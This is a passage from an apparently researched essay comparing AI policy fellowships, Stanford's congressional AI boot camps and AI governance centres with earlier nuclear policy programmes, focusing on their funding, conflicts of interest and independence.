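The two programs' success rates are hard to compare. Horizon reports that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025. TechCongress also reports that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. Horizon's figure is higher partly because it counts all policy jobs, possibly including those at think tanks. Neither program compares its fellows with rejected finalists, as Linos and her co-authors did, so neither can show how many would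 have entered government without the fellowship.

In 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science added a "rapid response" group for AI to its policy fellowship. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, had an interview on August 15, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30, according to Wagstaff (2026). No university could create and fill a professorship that quickly. Wagstaff advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI for a year.

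| Program | Leadership | Main funder | People in training | Permanent professorships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's nuclear center, first 25 years | Scientists and policy scholars | Ford | About 16 new fellows a year | Only through the Kennedy School |
| CSET, Georgetown | One director | Open Philanthropy, until 2025 | More than 50 staff | Mostly analysts and research fellows |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Social scientist and machine learning specialist | Open Philanthropy | Students, postdoctoral researchers, visitors | None from the 2025 grant |
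| Horizon | Independent nonprofit | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 35 fellows in 2026 | None |
| TechCongress | Independent nonprofit | No funder above 20 percent | 15 fellows in 2026 | None |

### Stanford's courses for congressional staff

Stanford's arms control center and the Hoover Institution, the university's conservative-leaning policy institute, helped start Stanford's technology courses for Congress. In August 2014 about two dozen House and Senate staff members spent three days at Stanford learning about cybersecurity, in a course that both organizations sponsored, according to the Hoover Institution (2014). Amy Zegart, who organized it with Herbert Lin, was co-director of the arms control center and a senior fellow at Hoover. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also names Russell Wald, who managed government affairs at Hoover and now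 runs HAI's daily work, as a co-founder of the courses.

The organizers started with modest hopes. In *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, Wald told VentureBeat that someone on the Intelligence Committee had said it would be a service to the nation to raise staff knowledge of AI from three to five on a ten-point scale.

The program added AI in 2019, at its fourth course. Lin was still one of the leaders, but the arms control center was no longer a sponsor. The sponsors were now Hoover, HAI and Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019). In one exercise, staff members played the managers of a hospital after criminals had locked its computers for ransom. One participant was completely opposed to paying as a matter of policy but felt obliged to pay in the role of a manager.

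HAI began its own annual AI course in 2022. It drew 24 staff members that year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. The program for August 2026 has biographies of 24 participants, including aides to the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley and the Democrat Adam Schiff. None of the biographies mentions a degree in computer science.

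The 2026 course had 15 sessions over three days, plus dinners and laboratory visits. Mykel Kochenderfer, the arms control center's incoming co-director, spoke about safe AI, and Zegart about national security. Other sessions covered health care, schools and energy. The one session on chips and computing power lasted an hour, which is enough to explain why training compute matters but probably not for participants to practice estimating it. The short nuclear courses for officials had the same weakness.

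Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at one of the dinners. American export controls limit sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and the audience included a lawyer for the House committee on competition with China. Executives from Google, Microsoft and Palantir had spoken at the 2014 course. Executives know things that professors don't, but staff members who may later write rules for these companies should also hear from people who disagree with the executives.

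Stanford now has competitors in teaching AI to policymakers. Princeton held sessions for Congress and federal agencies in spring 2024, and Johns Hopkins taught about 50 congressional staff members in Washington that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

### Learning inside companies and government

Like the weapons laboratories before them, the leading AI companies know the most about their own technology. Universities cannot afford to train models as large, so a researcher who wants to see how a company builds one usually has to work there or for an evaluator that the company lets in.

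Companies therefore provide much of the technical training, and fellowships bring some of their former employees into government. Wagstaff's group included Serena Booth, who had worked at Google, and Soribel Feliz, formerly of Microsoft and Meta. People also move from government to companies. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies and sits on CSET's advisory board, according to CSET.

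People can also learn by working for a government evaluator. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can test models that outsiders never see, although the institute depends on companies for access, as its trouble with OpenAI's safeguards showed. As civil servants, they cannot publicly campaign against government policy. Company employees have even less freedom, and many own shares in their employer, so they may still have a financial interest in it after they leave.

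Higher pay also attracts people to AI companies. Horizon's salaries are generous by the standards of congressional staff, but the leading companies pay experienced researchers far more. Edwin Lyman, the string theorist who offered to work at Princeton for free, had no such high-paying alternative in his own field.

People trained at a company or a government institute may understand current AI better than anyone at a university. But few of them can publish what they know and criticize both companies and governments. Princeton's physicists were unusual because they could do these things.

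### Whose interests the experts serve

J. Nathan Matias, who runs a research group on technology and society, read Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* as a warning about AI experts. In an August 2026 essay, he suggested that "safety" and "alignment" could be flexible enough to support whatever policy the speaker prefers, as "stability" was for the advisers in Wilson's book. Technology companies that control the definitions could then steer public policy. He also wondered whether well-funded scientists who warn of AI catastrophe are trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex, including the job security it gave its experts.

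Wilson told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of the kind he studied. Many of the arrangements in his book were hidden at the time, and he thought it might take a future historian to understand today's.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in early 2021. Around then, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, another senior member of CSET. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements raised reasonable concerns that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports this history and Buchanan's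 reply.

Buchanan was responding to these critics, not Matias, when he said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that he was appointed under a law Congress had passed to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had used it too. The documents help his case on one point. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donor was not paying for his White House work.

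Horizon is more open to this criticism because it pays its fellows directly. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows have a range of views, and that the host office directs each fellow's work. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

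One of those Republicans, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the Horizon fellow working there had helped shape the bill. The newspaper showed that the fellow had the opportunity to influence policy, but not that the fellow or the funder did so.

Both sides of the export dispute have financial interests, since Nvidia loses sales under controls that Anthropic supports. Matias admits that arguing for independent evaluation is a financial argument too, because it would create jobs for researchers like Matias. Some claims about AI are also easier to test than forecasts of nuclear war were. METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while nobody could run an experiment on deterrence.

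The stronger concern is that much of the field depends on one donor. Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of CSET and Horizon and pays for Oxford's program in technical AI governance. Ford had a similar position among the nuclear centers, but it did not own part of a weapons laboratory, whereas Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, held shares in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved those shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits from them personally, but if the charity keeps them, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

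As a simpler safeguard, TechCongress takes no money from technology companies and caps each funder's share of its budget at 20 percent. It therefore needs at least five funders and can survive the loss of any one of them.

### Why AI researchers move into policy

People in these programs mostly say they want to be useful. Nitya Nadgir, who began a two-year fellowship at Princeton's technology policy center in 2023, said she always knew she wanted to "make an impact" and traced her interest in policy to advocacy in high school (Huo Family Foundation, *In Conversation With…Nitya Nadgir, CITP Emerging Scholar at Princeton University*, 2024). Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House (QOSHE, *Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Buchanan said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United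 States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe.

None of them mentions guilt, but none had built a leading AI model. They resemble the physicists who joined in the 1970s and 1980s more than the Manhattan Project scientists in that respect. Programs and reporters also chose whom to feature. TechCongress selects people who want to work on big problems and turns away those with narrow policy agendas, so its fellows' stated motives partly reflect its selection criteria.

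The clearest difference is that physicists such as Frank von Hippel left an overcrowded specialty, while an AI researcher who enters policy now leaves a field with plenty of well-paid work. Those who make the move are therefore more likely to be sincerely interested in policy, but programs lose candidates who care about policy and cannot afford the pay cut.

### New centers or more fellowships

One argument for fellowships is that AI researchers usually don't know how government works, and a year in a Senate office teaches that better than a year on a campus. AI researchers today can easily find somewhere to learn the technology, unlike a young physicist interested in nuclear weapons in 1973. Fellowships can also change subjects more quickly than tenured posts.

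Independent institutes can train researchers without waiting for a university to create a post. GovAI, a British institute that began at Oxford, reports that it took on 11 new Research Scholars and offered three former ones longer-term posts (GovAI 2026). Like the nuclear centers' fellows, the scholars do their own research, but the institute cannot give them tenure.

The case for university centers depends on what happens after the first year or two. A congressional fellow works for a politician and usually cannot publish criticism of that politician's policy. An analyst at an institute may depend on the same donor for the next grant. Neither has the tenure that protected Theodore Postol at MIT. Matias wants people who test AI independently to have stable, middle-class jobs, as people who test medicines and cars do, but would put those jobs in government, nonprofits and auditing firms as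 well as universities.

Tenure would not give professors access to company data, and the old centers often failed to get tenured posts. Computer science departments seem more welcoming, so a university could now hire someone to check AI companies' claims without creating a new kind of professorship.

Fellowships are the better way to supply Congress and federal agencies with people who understand AI, and they already train more of them each year than the nuclear centers did. However, they are poorly suited to training critics who can follow a disputed claim for a decade. Oxford's program is better suited to that because its researchers publish their own technical work, but its grant runs out in about 2029.
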